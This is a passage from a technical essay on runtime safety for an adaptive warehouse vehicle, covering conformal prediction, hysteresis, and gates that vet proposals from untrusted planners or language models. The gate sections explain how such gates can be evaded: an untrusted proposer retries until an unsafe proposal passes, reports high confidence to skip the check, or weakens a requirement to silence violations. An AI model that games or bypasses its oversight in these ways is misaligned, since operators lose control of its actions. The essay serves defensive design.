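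*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the online guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, give the extreme example of a rule whose sets contain either every possible outcome or none. If 5% of the sets are empty, the rule exactly meets a 5% target miss rate without predicting anything. They also distinguish the gap between the average miss probability and the target from the average size of the gap at each moment. If the probability of a miss is 0% all morning and 10% all afternoon, the average meets the 5% target, but the rule is five percentage points off at every moment.

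An upper limit on the level reduces the credit. With a limit of 0.10, at most 11 misses in a row are possible. The total still cannot exceed 0.05T + 6, because an upper limit can only make the rule more cautious. A lower limit above 0 makes the rule less cautious. The circle would then never cover the whole floor, so the first step of the proof would fail.

Tight control of the average has a drawback even when nothing changes. An ideal predictor, with a miss probability of exactly 5% every time, would average 500 misses in 10,000 predictions, with a standard deviation of 22, and would exceed 506 misses in more than a third of such runs. ACI never exceeds 506, so it must be correcting for luck. After a lucky stretch it shrinks the circle, although the pickers are as unpredictable as before.

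In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that every rule with such tight control has a drawback of this kind. If the permitted gap shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a rule can stay within it on any data and still match the ordinary method's accuracy at each moment on stable data, up to a constant factor. If the gap has to shrink faster, as ACI's 96/T does, accuracy suffers. Their own rule uses the ordinary method and intervenes only when the count of misses is about to leave the permitted range. This is a reason not to write a safety specification that requires a long-run rate much steadier than chance would make it.

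### Groups and rare situations

People on foot near the loading bay are either pickers or truck drivers. If one prediction in 20 concerns a driver, a rule could miss every driver and no picker and still meet its target miss rate of 5%. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that this can happen to any group whose share of the data equals the target. The misses could also all occur in one type of situation, such as at blind corners.

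If the groups do not overlap, the designer can keep a separate level for each. Then at most 0.05 × 500 + 6 = 31 of 500 predictions about drivers could be misses, or 6.2%. But a driver at a blind corner on the night shift belongs to three groups, and three separate rules would give three circles. Always using the largest would make the vehicle slower than necessary.

Bharti and colleagues' method, POGO, computes a single radius from all the groups a person belongs to and needs no step size. Its guarantee is weak for small groups. For 10,000 predictions, two groups and errors of up to 3 m, the formula allows a miss rate of about 14% in a group with 500 predictions and 6.4% in one with 9,500. The vehicle also has to identify who is a driver before it makes the prediction.

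Finer groups do not guarantee a miss rate for each single situation. A group with only 20 predictions could have 7 misses (35%) under its own ACI rule. A long-run bound is uninformative for a situation that occurs once, so the designer has to rely on the guard or on a speed limit that is safe in the worst case.

### Adapting faster

Raising the step size γ to 0.05 cuts the longest possible run of misses from 106 to 22. But the level then climbs from 0.05 to 1 after only 380 quiet predictions, and a single miss at 0.05 lowers it to 0.0025, where the circle is almost as large as the largest recent error. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses ACI to make a learned model's safety predictions more pessimistic, notes the same trade-off between speed and stability.

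Shrinking the steps over time would steady the level but make the rule slow to respond to change. Bharti and colleagues simulated 50,000 predictions for 50 groups and made the errors of one rare group jump a third of the way through. A rule with shrinking steps no longer kept that group's miss rate close to the target. Two rules with fixed steps did, but they produced long runs of misses. POGO kept the runs short, although its coverage was 1–2% below target on real hospital and share price data. Bharti and colleagues report the longest run of misses in any group, which a safety assessor should ask for alongside the average.

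Other methods guarantee the miss rate over shorter periods. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the inventors of ACI later obtained a guarantee for all intervals of a given length, under mild smoothness assumptions, and Bhatnagar and colleagues extended this to intervals of any length. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) presents a different method, which also corrects old predictions whenever new data arrive, so that all the errors used for calibration reflect current conditions. In tests on synthetic and real data, its intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage close to the target.

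DriftOCP, a method by Liang and colleagues, explicitly tests for change. It keeps its radius fixed for a while and compares the number of misses in every recent window with the target. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, it restarts calibration. With N abrupt changes in T steps, the average gap at each moment is of order √((N+1)/T), and no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

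That result assumes independent data, but successive predictions about the same picker are closely related. The constants in the proof are also impractical. For a calibration round that starts at step 9,841 with a 5% target, the theorem's alarm would go off only after about 6,750 misses in a row. A designer would have to set a far more sensitive alarm and test it, because the theorem would not cover it.

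### From misses to losses and decisions

ACI treats all misses as equally bad. Conformal risk control replaces the miss with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of nearby people who leave their circles. In the basic form of the method, engineers choose a setting once, using n recorded situations. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for decisions, which is to choose the least cautious setting whose average loss over the recorded situations is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. The expected loss in the next situation is then at most ε, if that situation comes from the same mix as the recorded ones and more caution never increases the loss.

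For a limit of 0.002 and no recorded contacts, 499 situations are enough, a third of the 1,497 needed for 95% confidence. The claim is weaker, however, because the 0.002 is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineers might have collected, and their own set may by chance contain fewer contacts than most. They also need to know how each situation would have ended at every candidate setting, which the vehicle's own slowdowns hide.

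The online form updates the setting after each loss, as ACI does after each miss. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) analyses late feedback. If the delay is at most d steps, the average loss over T steps differs from the target by at most B/(ηT) + (d+1)/T, where B is the largest possible prediction error and η is the step size. With B = 3 m, η = 0.1 m and T = 10,000, the first term is 0.003. If staff determine the losses from recordings up to 1,000 steps later, the second term is about 0.1, so the delay adds far more to the bound than the step size does.

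Staff may also be unable to follow up every case, so Wang and Simeone's method selects some at random and gives their losses extra weight to make up for the rest. This works because the selection is random. Cases that go missing because a sensor failed are likely to be worse than average, and reweighting the others cannot correct for that.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that never learn how their own predictions turned out. One example is a lightweight safety monitor for a language model, which either handles an input itself or passes it to a human or a stronger model. If the monitor requests the right answer for about 1% of a million cases, chosen at random, its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by something on the order of one percentage point. The proof assumes that outcomes are fixed in advance. That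 may be reasonable for a stored text, but a picker reacts to what the vehicle does.

Lekeufack and colleagues apply the update directly to decisions. The system becomes less cautious as a setting λ increases, and after each decision λ becomes λ + η(ε − loss). A prediction set can always include the whole floor as a last resort, but for decisions the designer has to show that a last resort exists. The theorem requires some setting at which the average loss over a fixed number K of steps is no higher than ε, whatever happens. Lekeufack and colleagues call a system with such a setting "eventually safe".

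The simulated conveyor belt suits the method well because the robot's failed grasps are frequent and do little harm, and the system detects them immediately. The rule adjusted the belt's speed so that the robot dropped no more than 5% of the items, and it met this target over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps.

Their other robot crossed a busy square among pedestrians from a video recording, aiming to keep an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. It crossed without a collision in 16 to 17 s when η was 100 or more, but collided at η = 50. A planner that ignored people also collided, yet it kept an average distance of 4.1 m, more than any version of the adaptive robot did. All the robots that collided met the 2 m average. The loss was a poor measure of safety, and no bound on its long-run average could have corrected that.

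The warehouse threshold has two further problems, one of which is the speed at which it recovers. Suppose a single contact lowers the threshold from 0.005 to 0.001, and the site tolerates one contact in 100,000 hours. The rises between contacts have to balance the fall, so the threshold would take 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, to climb back. If the rule instead responds to near misses, and the site tolerates one in 10 hours of driving, the threshold climbs back in 10 hours. It then rises by 0.0004 an hour, which is just within the specified limit.

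The other problem is that the vehicle can still hit somebody at the blind corner when the threshold is 0.001, the bottom of its permitted range. The system is therefore not eventually safe, and the theorem does not apply. It could apply if the rule stopped the vehicle completely, rather than slowing it to a crawl, whenever the next step would take the threshold below 0.001, and if only near misses with a moving vehicle counted as losses.

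Even then, the bound applies to an average over time. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that adaptive conformal methods generally fail to give probabilistic guarantees for control. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) offers an alternative that handles changes in the data caused by the system's own actions. It starts from a policy with acceptable risk and uses that policy's data to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it. The surroundings must stay the same, so a new warehouse layout may require another calibration.

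| Method | What it limits | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ACI (Gibbs and Candès) | Long-run miss rate | The outcome after every prediction |
| POGO (Bharti and colleagues) | Long-run miss rate in each group | Every outcome, and group membership beforehand |
| DriftOCP (Liang and colleagues) | Average gap at each moment | Every outcome, from independent data |
| Retrospective adjustment | Miss rate, as measured in tests | Every outcome |
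| Semi-bandit methods | Long-run miss rate | The outcome only when the set contained it |
| Online risk control (Wang and Simeone) | Long-run average loss | Losses, possibly late, from all cases or a random selection |
| Separate queries (Skalse and colleagues) | Long-run miss rate | The right answer in a small random share of cases |
| Conformal decision theory (Lekeufack and colleagues) | Long-run average loss of decisions | The loss after every decision |
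| Conformal policy control | Risk of the new policy | Data from a safe policy in the same surroundings |

### Slowing down and speeding up again

A risk manager can also be unstable even when its threshold is well chosen. Suppose a picker is standing near the aisle, and the estimator calculates the risk as 0.0015 times the vehicle's current speed in m/s. At 2 m/s the estimate is 0.003, which exceeds the threshold of 0.002, so the vehicle slows to 0.3 m/s. This lowers the estimate to 0.00045, and once the 5 s in the response requirement have passed, the vehicle speeds up. The estimate exceeds the threshold again when the speed passes 1.33 m/s. If the vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s², the cycle repeats about every 7 s while the picker stands still.

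*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) calls such frequent switching chattering and notes that it can wear down actuators. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that switching too often between two controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate levels for slowing down and for speeding up again. The vehicle slows when the estimate exceeds the trigger level of 0.002 and speeds up only when it drops below a lower release level. A release level of 0.001 would not stop this cycle, because the estimate at a crawl is only 0.00045. The release level has to be below 0.0003, because an estimate of 0.0003 at 0.3 m/s corresponds to the trigger level of 0.002 at 2 m/s.

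Estimating the risk of driving at 2 m/s whatever the vehicle is doing, as in the bow-tie calculation, is simpler. The estimate then stays at 0.003 until the picker leaves, and the gap between the slowing threshold and the release level only has to be wide enough to cover noise in the estimate. If the estimate wavers between 0.0017 and 0.0023, a single threshold of 0.002 makes the vehicle switch repeatedly, but adding a release level of 0.001 keeps it slow. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for safe robot software, also uses separate regions for handing control to the safe controller and taking it back, and warns that too small a gap makes repeated switching more likely.

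If the estimate can change only gradually, the gap also guarantees a minimum time between switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves this for a general class of systems. With a gap of 0.001 and a maximum change of 0.0002 per second, the minimum time is 5 s. But the estimate jumps when somebody steps out from behind a rack, so the designer also needs a timer to enforce a minimum time.

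A minimum wait of 10 s between switches allows at most 360 switches an hour. However, if the wait applies in both directions, it could keep the vehicle at full speed for 10 s, or 20 m, after the estimate exceeds the trigger level, so it should apply only to speeding up. The vehicle can then return to full speed at most 360 times an hour, with a slowdown before each return. The wait alone would only lengthen the original cycle from 7 s to about 11 s, so the vehicle also needs the two levels.

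*An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) uses a stricter condition, requiring the risk to have been acceptable for T seconds before normal operation resumes. Its proof that the controller works still holds, but the system reduces risk in more of its possible states and operates normally in fewer. In a busy aisle where the risk estimate rises above the release level every few seconds, the vehicle might move slowly all day.

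In 10 s at a crawl, the vehicle covers 3 m instead of 20 m, which delays it by 8.5 s. Sixty unnecessary waits an hour would add up to 8.5 minutes. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) also notes that long waiting times slow a system's return to the desired state. A designer can recover some of the time by setting a minimum for the average wait instead of for every wait. The vehicle can then occasionally return quickly if it has not switched much recently.

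When the threshold itself moves, the two levels have to move with it, except that the release level must not rise during a slowdown.

The update rule can oscillate too, over days instead of seconds. Suppose the threshold climbs from 0.001 to 0.005 in 10 hours of driving, but staff need 24 hours of driving to confirm a near miss. The vehicle then spends 14 hours at the least cautious setting before the first confirmed near miss can lower the threshold. Several confirmations may arrive together and push it back to 0.001, and the climb starts again. To prevent this, the rule can count every suspected near miss as real until staff review it. False alarms then keep the vehicle slow for a day, which gives the site a reason to review them sooner.

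## Checking changes proposed by a component that is not trusted

The update rules so far have been short formulas. A designer might instead want a learned planner to propose the vehicle's movements, or a language model to read near-miss reports and propose a new requirement. Nobody can prove much about such a component, and its developers may replace it every few months. The designer can add a gate, a separate component that checks the proposals and decides which take effect. The safety argument should then depend on the gate alone, so that it still holds when the proposing component changes.

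*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a gate on actions, and *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) analyses a gate on changes to a requirement, including its threshold. Both are preprints from September 2026, and neither seems to have a published reply yet. Wan and colleagues label theirs a draft and report no experiments, and Lanotte's experiments are simulations.

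### Repeated tries

Suppose the planner proposes a way around a blind corner ten times a second, and the gate simulates each proposal before deciding whether to admit it. The simulation is imperfect, so the gate admits each unsafe proposal with probability 0.05. If the vehicle slowed to a crawl after the first rejection, the probability of an unsafe manoeuvre would be at most 0.05. But planners usually try again with a slightly different proposal. If ten proposals in a row are unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, it admits at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. After 50 unsafe proposals, or five seconds, the probability is 0.92.

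This can happen even if the planner is not trying to get around the gate. Wan and colleagues also show how much the risk depends on whether the errors are independent. If the gate makes the same error on every variant, ten tries are no worse than one. If no two errors coincide, the probability of at least one error is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 after ten tries and reaches 1 after 20. A designer who does not know how the errors are related has to assume this worst case.

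The success formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) implies that the share of admitted proposals that are unsafe depends on the planner as well as the gate. Suppose the gate admits 90% of safe proposals and 5% of unsafe ones. If half the proposals are safe, unsafe ones make up 0.025/0.475, or 5%, of those admitted. If only 1% are safe, unsafe ones make up 0.0495/0.0585, or 85%. A new planner that rarely proposes safe changes at one corner can therefore undermine the safety argument even if the gate is unchanged.

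Language models show the same pattern. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that the more attempts a model needed before a checker accepted its answer, the more likely the accepted answer was to be wrong. It also proves this for a simple mathematical model of the checker. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), models wrote programs until one passed a set of tests. They solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks, more of the programs that passed were faulty. If a faulty program does enough damage compared with the benefit of a correct one, it is best to make no attempts at all.

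A simple remedy is to cap the number of tries and divide the permitted error probability equally among them. If the total may not exceed 0.05, each check may err with probability at most 0.005 for ten tries, or 0.001 for 50. These limits are sufficient whether or not the errors are independent. A stricter check also rejects more safe proposals, so the vehicle spends more time driving very slowly.

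The designer can also calibrate the gate on whole episodes, including retries. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) does this for AI agents that use software tools. In a simulation with 20 steps per episode, a gate set to allow unsafe actions in at most 5% of episodes allowed them in 4.86%. Such a gate works better if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a two-step example from the same paper, the second attempt is a violation with probability 0.6 if the gate blocked a suspicious first attempt, and 0.02 if it blocked a harmless-looking one. A gate that doesn't take the first attempt into account performs worse at the same level of risk. The calibration depends on how a particular agent behaves, so it does not carry over to a new agent.

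### Certifying the actions before the proposal arrives

Wan and colleagues instead have the gate first compute the set of actions that it can show to be safe in the current situation, and only then check the planner's proposal. If the proposal is in the set, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.

Suppose the gate calculates that the vehicle will first see a standing person at the next corner from 1.5 m away. The vehicle can stop in that distance from about 1.64 m/s, so the set of allowed speeds contains every speed up to 1.64 m/s. The gate will reject 1.8 m/s no matter how many proposals the planner makes.

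The error to control is the set containing any unsafe action. If the rack hides people until they are 1 m away, the safe limit is 1.24 m/s, and the set wrongly includes the speeds from 1.24 to 1.64 m/s. A planner that prefers to drive fast would choose one of those speeds every time. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst possible planner, which knows both the true situation and the set and picks an unsafe action whenever it can, carries out an unsafe proposal exactly as often as the set contains one. Limiting unsafe proposals for every planner therefore requires a bound on how often the set contains an unsafe action. Such a bound is not strictly necessary for safety, because an action that the gate cannot certify may still be harmless.

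The theorem requires that the planner cannot bypass the gate. If 1% of motor commands arrive through a service port, the gate offers no protection against those commands. The planner also must not be able to enlarge the set. It can safely make the gate exclude some actions, but if the gate skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence, a planner that always reports high confidence bypasses the gate completely.

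This condition is harder to meet for a software agent than for a vehicle with one motor controller, because an agent with access to a command line can often cause the same effect in several ways. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) therefore excludes from its safety claim actions that bypass the checking interface and changes in the world that the interface cannot observe.

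*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) adds conditions on the gate's timing and memory. The gate must decide before the action takes effect, handle one request at a time, and block the request if the gate itself fails. It should judge each request against the actions that actually took place, because a rejected request changed nothing. But the gate's memory should not be reset after each rejection. If a supervisor withdraws permission for the night setting and the gate rejects the planner's next request, a reset could erase the withdrawal and let the following request through.

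The Simplex architecture is a special case of this scheme, with one proposal per decision and exact knowledge of the situation. Wan and colleagues analyse only a single gate. Their bound would need a new proof if one gate checked speed and another checked steering. A turn that was dangerous only because it was both fast and tight could then pass both gates.

### Adding up the risk of each decision

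The probability of a safety violation over a whole journey is at most the sum of the risks of the individual decisions, plus the probability that the analysis done before release, including the analysis of the fallback, is wrong. The bound stays the same if the developers replace the planner halfway through the journey.

A total error probability of 0.01, divided equally over 10,000 decisions, allows one in a million for each. At ten decisions a second, the vehicle makes 10,000 decisions in less than 17 minutes. It makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, so the same total allows about 3.5 in 100 million for each. Confirming even the one-in-a-million rate at 95% confidence would take about 3 million independent trials without an error.

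Wan and colleagues therefore advise against testing actions statistically. They would confine all the uncertainty to the estimate of the current state, such as the positions of people and the vehicle's braking. The estimator gives a region of possible states, and a fixed calculation allows only actions that are safe in every state in the region. If the true state stays within the region for the whole journey with probability 0.99, the decisions together add at most 0.01 to the risk, no matter how many there are.

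A region that reliable is difficult to obtain. If the vehicle measures 13 quantities and gives each a 95% interval, all the intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time when the errors are independent. The region also has to be valid whatever the planner does, so calibrating it on journeys with today's planner is not enough. Adaptive conformal inference would not provide such a region either, because it limits only how often the true values fall outside the region in the long run.

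The fixed calculation may itself contain a mistake. In a case from *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates a geometric shape, and a gate with fixed rules measured the result against every clause of the specification. The engineers checked the gate with tests and a code review instead of a formal proof. They also deliberately altered a correct program and confirmed that the gate rejected the altered versions. Any gap in such a gate is present on every try, so a model that keeps varying its proposals may produce a faulty one that passes. After three rejections, the procedure would have required an engineer to write the program and pass the same gate.

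### When safe and dangerous situations look alike

At the blind corner, the vehicle's scanner sees the same rack whether or not a picker is standing behind it. Driving on at 2 m/s is safe in one case and dangerous in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that for any gate

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability that the gate's set contains an unsafe action when somebody is there, and β is the probability that the gate forbids full speed when nobody is there. The third term, δ, measures how well the data distinguish the two cases. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any group of sensor readings differs between the cases, so it is 0 if the data look the same in both and 1 if they never overlap.

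With δ = 0, a gate that permits full speed at 90% of empty corners must also permit it at 90% or more of occupied ones, because it uses only the data and so cannot treat the two cases differently. With δ = 0.3, it still permits full speed at 60% or more of occupied corners. For the gate to permit full speed at 90% of empty corners with a risk of one in a million, δ has to be almost 0.9.

A better decision rule cannot avoid this limit, and neither can longer observation if the sensors never receive the missing information. The companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), studies a related case in which the data reveal only part of what matters. For instance, whether the vehicle can stop in time depends on the distance to a person and the grip of the floor. More scanner readings make the distance estimate more precise but contain no information about the grip.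 The gate can therefore never certify the speed from the readings unless the designer has a lower limit for the grip from another source.

The designer can exclude the dangerous situation beforehand, for example with a barrier that keeps pickers out of the aisle. The designer can also permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as driving at up to 1.24 m/s if a standing picker might be 1 m ahead. If no such action exists, the gate has to use the fallback. At the blind corner, where contact is possible even at a crawl, the designer would have to state the guarantee in terms of injury instead of contact.

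A ceiling sensor can help because it adds information. Suppose it always reports an empty corner as clear and misses 1% of pickers. Then δ = 0.99, and a gate that permits full speed at every empty corner also permits it at 1% of occupied corners. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often pickers stand at the corners.

### Letting software revise a requirement

Lanotte's gate addresses requirements that become outdated. For example, a hospital monitor might check that staff document an intervention within a set time after a low blood oxygen alarm. If staffing or sensors change, the monitor may report repeated violations, and it cannot distinguish worse care from a time limit that no longer fits. A learned component could propose a new requirement, but if it can rewrite the requirement freely, the easiest way to stop the violations is to weaken the requirement.

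In this scheme, a requirement states that a response must follow a trigger within a time window in at least a given share of cases. The trigger and the response each have a protected part and an adjustable part, and the two protected parts form the protected core. Either part of the trigger is enough to start a case, but a response succeeds only if it satisfies both of its parts. Therefore, no number of revisions can exempt a critical case from the requirement or allow a success without the protected response. The designer also lists the permitted combinations of time window and required share.

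A revision goes through five steps:

1. **Drift alarm.** The monitor compares the success rates in the two most recent blocks of completed cases. A large enough drop permits a proposal but does not count as evidence for it.
2. **Proposal.** The untrusted component suggests one or more new versions, using any data collected so far.
3. **Structural check.** The gate discards every version that alters the protected core, changes more than one adjustable part or leaves the permitted values. It selects at most one of the rest.
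4. **Fresh evidence.** The old version stays in force while the gate also evaluates the selected version on cases that begin after the selection.
5. **Activation.** Once the evidence is sufficient, the new version applies from the next event onwards.

The evidence has to come from new cases because the component may have chosen the version that happened to fit the old data. If eight versions each have a true success rate of 89%, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 cases, the best score will average about 93%. The expected success rate of that version on new cases is still 89%.

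The monitor judges each case by the version that was in force when the case began. In Lanotte's simulated hospital, an intervention six time steps after the alarm meets a window of 1 to 8 steps but not one of 1 to 3. If the monitor used the version in force when the case ended, a revision in the meantime would change the verdict. The vehicle had the same problem when it left its crawl early because its software compared old estimates with a new threshold.

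The designer could use the scheme to protect the upper end of the warehouse vehicle's range. The protected trigger would be an estimate above 0.005, and the protected response would be slowing to a crawl. The adjustable trigger would be an estimate above the current threshold. The vehicle would still have to slow for every estimate above 0.005, wherever the software moved the threshold.

But this requirement would be a poor test of a higher threshold. If the software raises the threshold from 0.002 to 0.005, an estimate of 0.004 no longer triggers the requirement, so the vehicle can drive on without violating it. To test the change, the designer needs a requirement whose trigger does not depend on the threshold, such as that the vehicle passes every person at a corner without a near miss.

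### Critical cases hidden in the average

A new version can leave the protected core intact and still fail in the cases the core exists for. The protected trigger still fires and the protected response is still mandatory, but the response never happens. A test of the overall success rate can miss this failure. Suppose 1% of cases are critical and the version fails in all of them, but succeeds in 99% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98%, which meets a 90% requirement.

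Lanotte calls this masked core failure. The remedy is to test the critical cases separately and activate a version only if it passes both this test and the overall test. In the experiments, a learned model proposed versions and ranked them by predicted overall success. It had no access to the success rate in critical cases, so any masked failures came from ordinary optimisation. When every critical case failed and every other case succeeded, the overall test alone accepted the version in all 200 runs with 1%, 3% or 5% critical cases, and in 167 of 200 runs with 7%. With both tests, the gate never accepted it.

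Lanotte then made 20% of the cases critical and varied how often they succeeded, with a minimum of 90% for both tests:

| Success in critical cases | Accepted by the overall test alone | Accepted by both tests | Median number of critical cases needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 of 100 runs | 0 | – |
| 88% | 100 of 100 | 0 | – |
| 92% | 100 of 100 | 0 | – |
| 95% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 4,177 |
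| 99% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1,160 |

The version with 92% success met the requirement, but the runs ended before the gate had enough evidence to accept it.

In the hospital simulation, with 30,000 alarms, the learned model proposed extending the response window from 3 to 8 time steps. With the longer window, the success rate was 95.3% overall but only 60.8% for critical alarms. The overall test accepted the change after 3,321 cases, while the combined test never accepted it. The structural check had already rejected another proposal, which removed the protected response. Running the gate took about three times as long as running the old monitor alone, but still less than a microsecond per event. Lanotte chose the probabilities to resemble a clinical workflow and did not estimate them from patient data.

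The designer has to define the critical cases before seeing the results. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (2026) simulated an analyst who monitors the error rates of several groups and always inspects the one that looks worst. With ten or more groups, ordinary confidence intervals contained the true error rate of the inspected group in at most 0.6% of runs. The definition also limits what the second test can find. If the designer lists blind corners as critical but forgets the loading bay, a version that fails only there can still pass.

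### An error budget for all revisions

Any statistical test will sometimes accept a bad version. If each test does so with probability 0.05 and the software proposes 20 bad versions, the gate will accept at least one with probability 0.64, assuming the errors are independent. This is the same problem of repeated tries, but over years instead of seconds.

Regulators call a slower form of this problem bio-creep, in which a product gradually gets worse through a series of approvals. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated repeated updates to medical software. Bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate. Two policies that did control it limited bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial updates. Lanotte's gate has a further safeguard for critical cases, because it compares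 every version with the same fixed minimum. A gate that only required each version to be almost as good as the previous one could let the success rate fall slightly with each update.

Lanotte controls the total by setting a lifetime error budget. With a budget of 0.05, the first revision may use 0.025, the second 0.0125, the third 0.00625 and so on, so the sum never exceeds 0.05 however many revisions follow. The gate divides each amount between the overall test and the critical test. The probability that it ever activates a version that fails to meet the minimum, but passes because the evidence overstates its success, is then at most 0.05. This bound holds for any proposing component, and the tests need not be independent. *SGM* (2025) proves a similar result for an earlier scheme, designed for AI systems that modify themselves. Both schemes fix the error allowance for a revision before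 the confirming evidence arrives.

The gate also has to account for checking the evidence after every new case, since a bad version may briefly look good. In one of Lanotte's experiments, the version's true success rate was 89.9% and the requirement was 90%. An ordinary test, repeated after every case, wrongly accepted the version in 190 of 1,000 runs. Two tests that spread their error allowance over all possible sample sizes did not accept it in any run.

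### What the evidence costs

Lanotte's test deducts a safety margin from the observed success rate and compares the result with the minimum. After q cases, with an error allowance of δ for the test, the margin is

√( ln(π²q²/6δ) / 2q )

In the first revision, the test of critical cases has an allowance of 0.0125. After 928 critical cases without a failure, the margin is just under 0.1, so the result just exceeds 90%. If 1% of cases are critical, the gate needs about 92,800 cases in all, which would take about six months at a site with 500 cases a day. The outdated requirement would stay in force during that time.

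Later revisions have smaller allowances but need only slightly more cases. By the same formula, the tenth revision needs about 1,270 faultless critical cases. Confirming a version that is only just above the minimum takes many more. With a 92% success rate and a 90% minimum, the gate needs about 32,000 critical cases, which explains the runs that ended too early.

Lanotte's test needs many cases partly because it makes few assumptions. When the true overall success rate was 98%, it needed a median of 1,461 cases to confirm that the rate was above 90%, while an exact test needed 240. The exact test assumes that cases are independent and have the same probability of success, which is doubtful when a change in conditions has triggered the gate.

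When harm is rare, this difference determines whether the method is usable. Suppose near misses may follow at most 0.2% of critical cases, so the minimum success rate is 99.8%. With an allowance of 0.0125, Lanotte's formula requires about 4.4 million faultless critical cases, while the exact test with the same schedule requires about 11,800. The formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is as loose here as it was for checking risk estimates. Lanotte notes that any sharper bound with the same guarantee could replace the inequality.

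Reusing old test cases would save more time. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) developed procedures for testing a series of changes to an algorithm on one dataset. The procedures correct for developers learning from earlier results. They approved substantially more beneficial changes than previous methods while still controlling the error rate. A warehouse could keep a library of critical encounters for this purpose, but after a drift alarm the library may no longer match the site.

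A slow test can also block further adaptation. Lanotte's protocol allows only one candidate for each active version, so if a candidate never accumulates enough evidence, all later proposals must wait. A designer who wants to allow several attempts has to divide the revision's error allowance among them in advance.

### After activation

Evidence gathered before a change is activated bounds failures afterwards only if conditions stay stable. Two warehouses could produce identical records until activation, even if one moves its racks the next day, and no test can distinguish them in advance. Lanotte states that the lifetime budget covers only errors about the cases in the evidence, and that any claim about later cases needs an extra assumption.

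That assumption is least convincing when the gate is in use. A drift alarm starts the process, so conditions have probably just changed, yet the assumption requires them to stay the same through months of testing and afterwards. Error control over many updates has a related problem. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same throughout.

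In another of Lanotte's experiments, conditions changed during the run, and success in critical cases fell from 99% to 97%, then 80%, then 55%. A gate with only the overall test activated an average of 4.8 versions per history, and in 27 of 100 simulated histories it activated one while success in critical cases was below the 90% minimum. The gate with both tests activated an average of 2.7 versions per history and never activated one while success was below that minimum. This is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it, because some of the evidence for a version can come from before a change in conditions and some from after it.

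The revision itself can also change the conditions. A hospital monitor can evaluate two time windows on the same alarms, provided that staff respond the same way under both. A risk threshold, however, affects what the vehicle does. When the vehicle slows down under the old threshold, there is no record of what would have happened if it had not, and the gate would need that information to judge a higher threshold.

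*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) discusses this problem for AI agents that improve themselves. Each change the agent makes affects the data used to judge the next one, but the usual guarantees assume that the data do not depend on the learner. Sengupta's architecture keeps the underlying language model fixed and requires changes to the agent's instructions and tools to pass gates that share an error budget. That the guarantees hold despite this feedback is still an unproven conjecture. Sengupta did not use the gate for changes to the agent's surrounding software in the live runs because it took too long, so the results on programming tasks do not show how well that gate works.

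For the vehicle, the designer can limit the damage by raising the threshold in small steps and monitoring each one. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a suitable monitor, which accumulates evidence that a safety condition no longer holds. It keeps the probability of a false alarm during an episode below a chosen level, however long the episode lasts. Engineers may revise the condition only between episodes. A low rate of false alarms does not guarantee quick detection, so near misses could still occur before the alarm.

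The vehicle also needs to be able to reverse a change quickly. Lanotte's protocol treats a return to the old version like any other revision, which could require another six months of evidence. The warehouse specification allows the threshold to fall immediately, so the vehicle can return from 0.003 to 0.002 as soon as an alarm sounds.

A designer who uses both gates has to ensure that a change approved by one does not make the action gate unsafe. Wan and colleagues' result allows developers to replace the planner freely, provided that the state estimate, the calculation of safe actions and the fallback do not change. A language model that could revise a threshold inside that calculation would be able to change the gate that is supposed to prevent the planner from causing harm. The designer can put those thresholds in the protected core, or prove the action gate safe for every value that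 the other gate could approve.

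## Testing how the system behaves while it adapts

Each proof or gate covers one part of the risk manager. The vehicle can still fail because of how its parts interact over a whole shift, and testing is the main way to find such failures.

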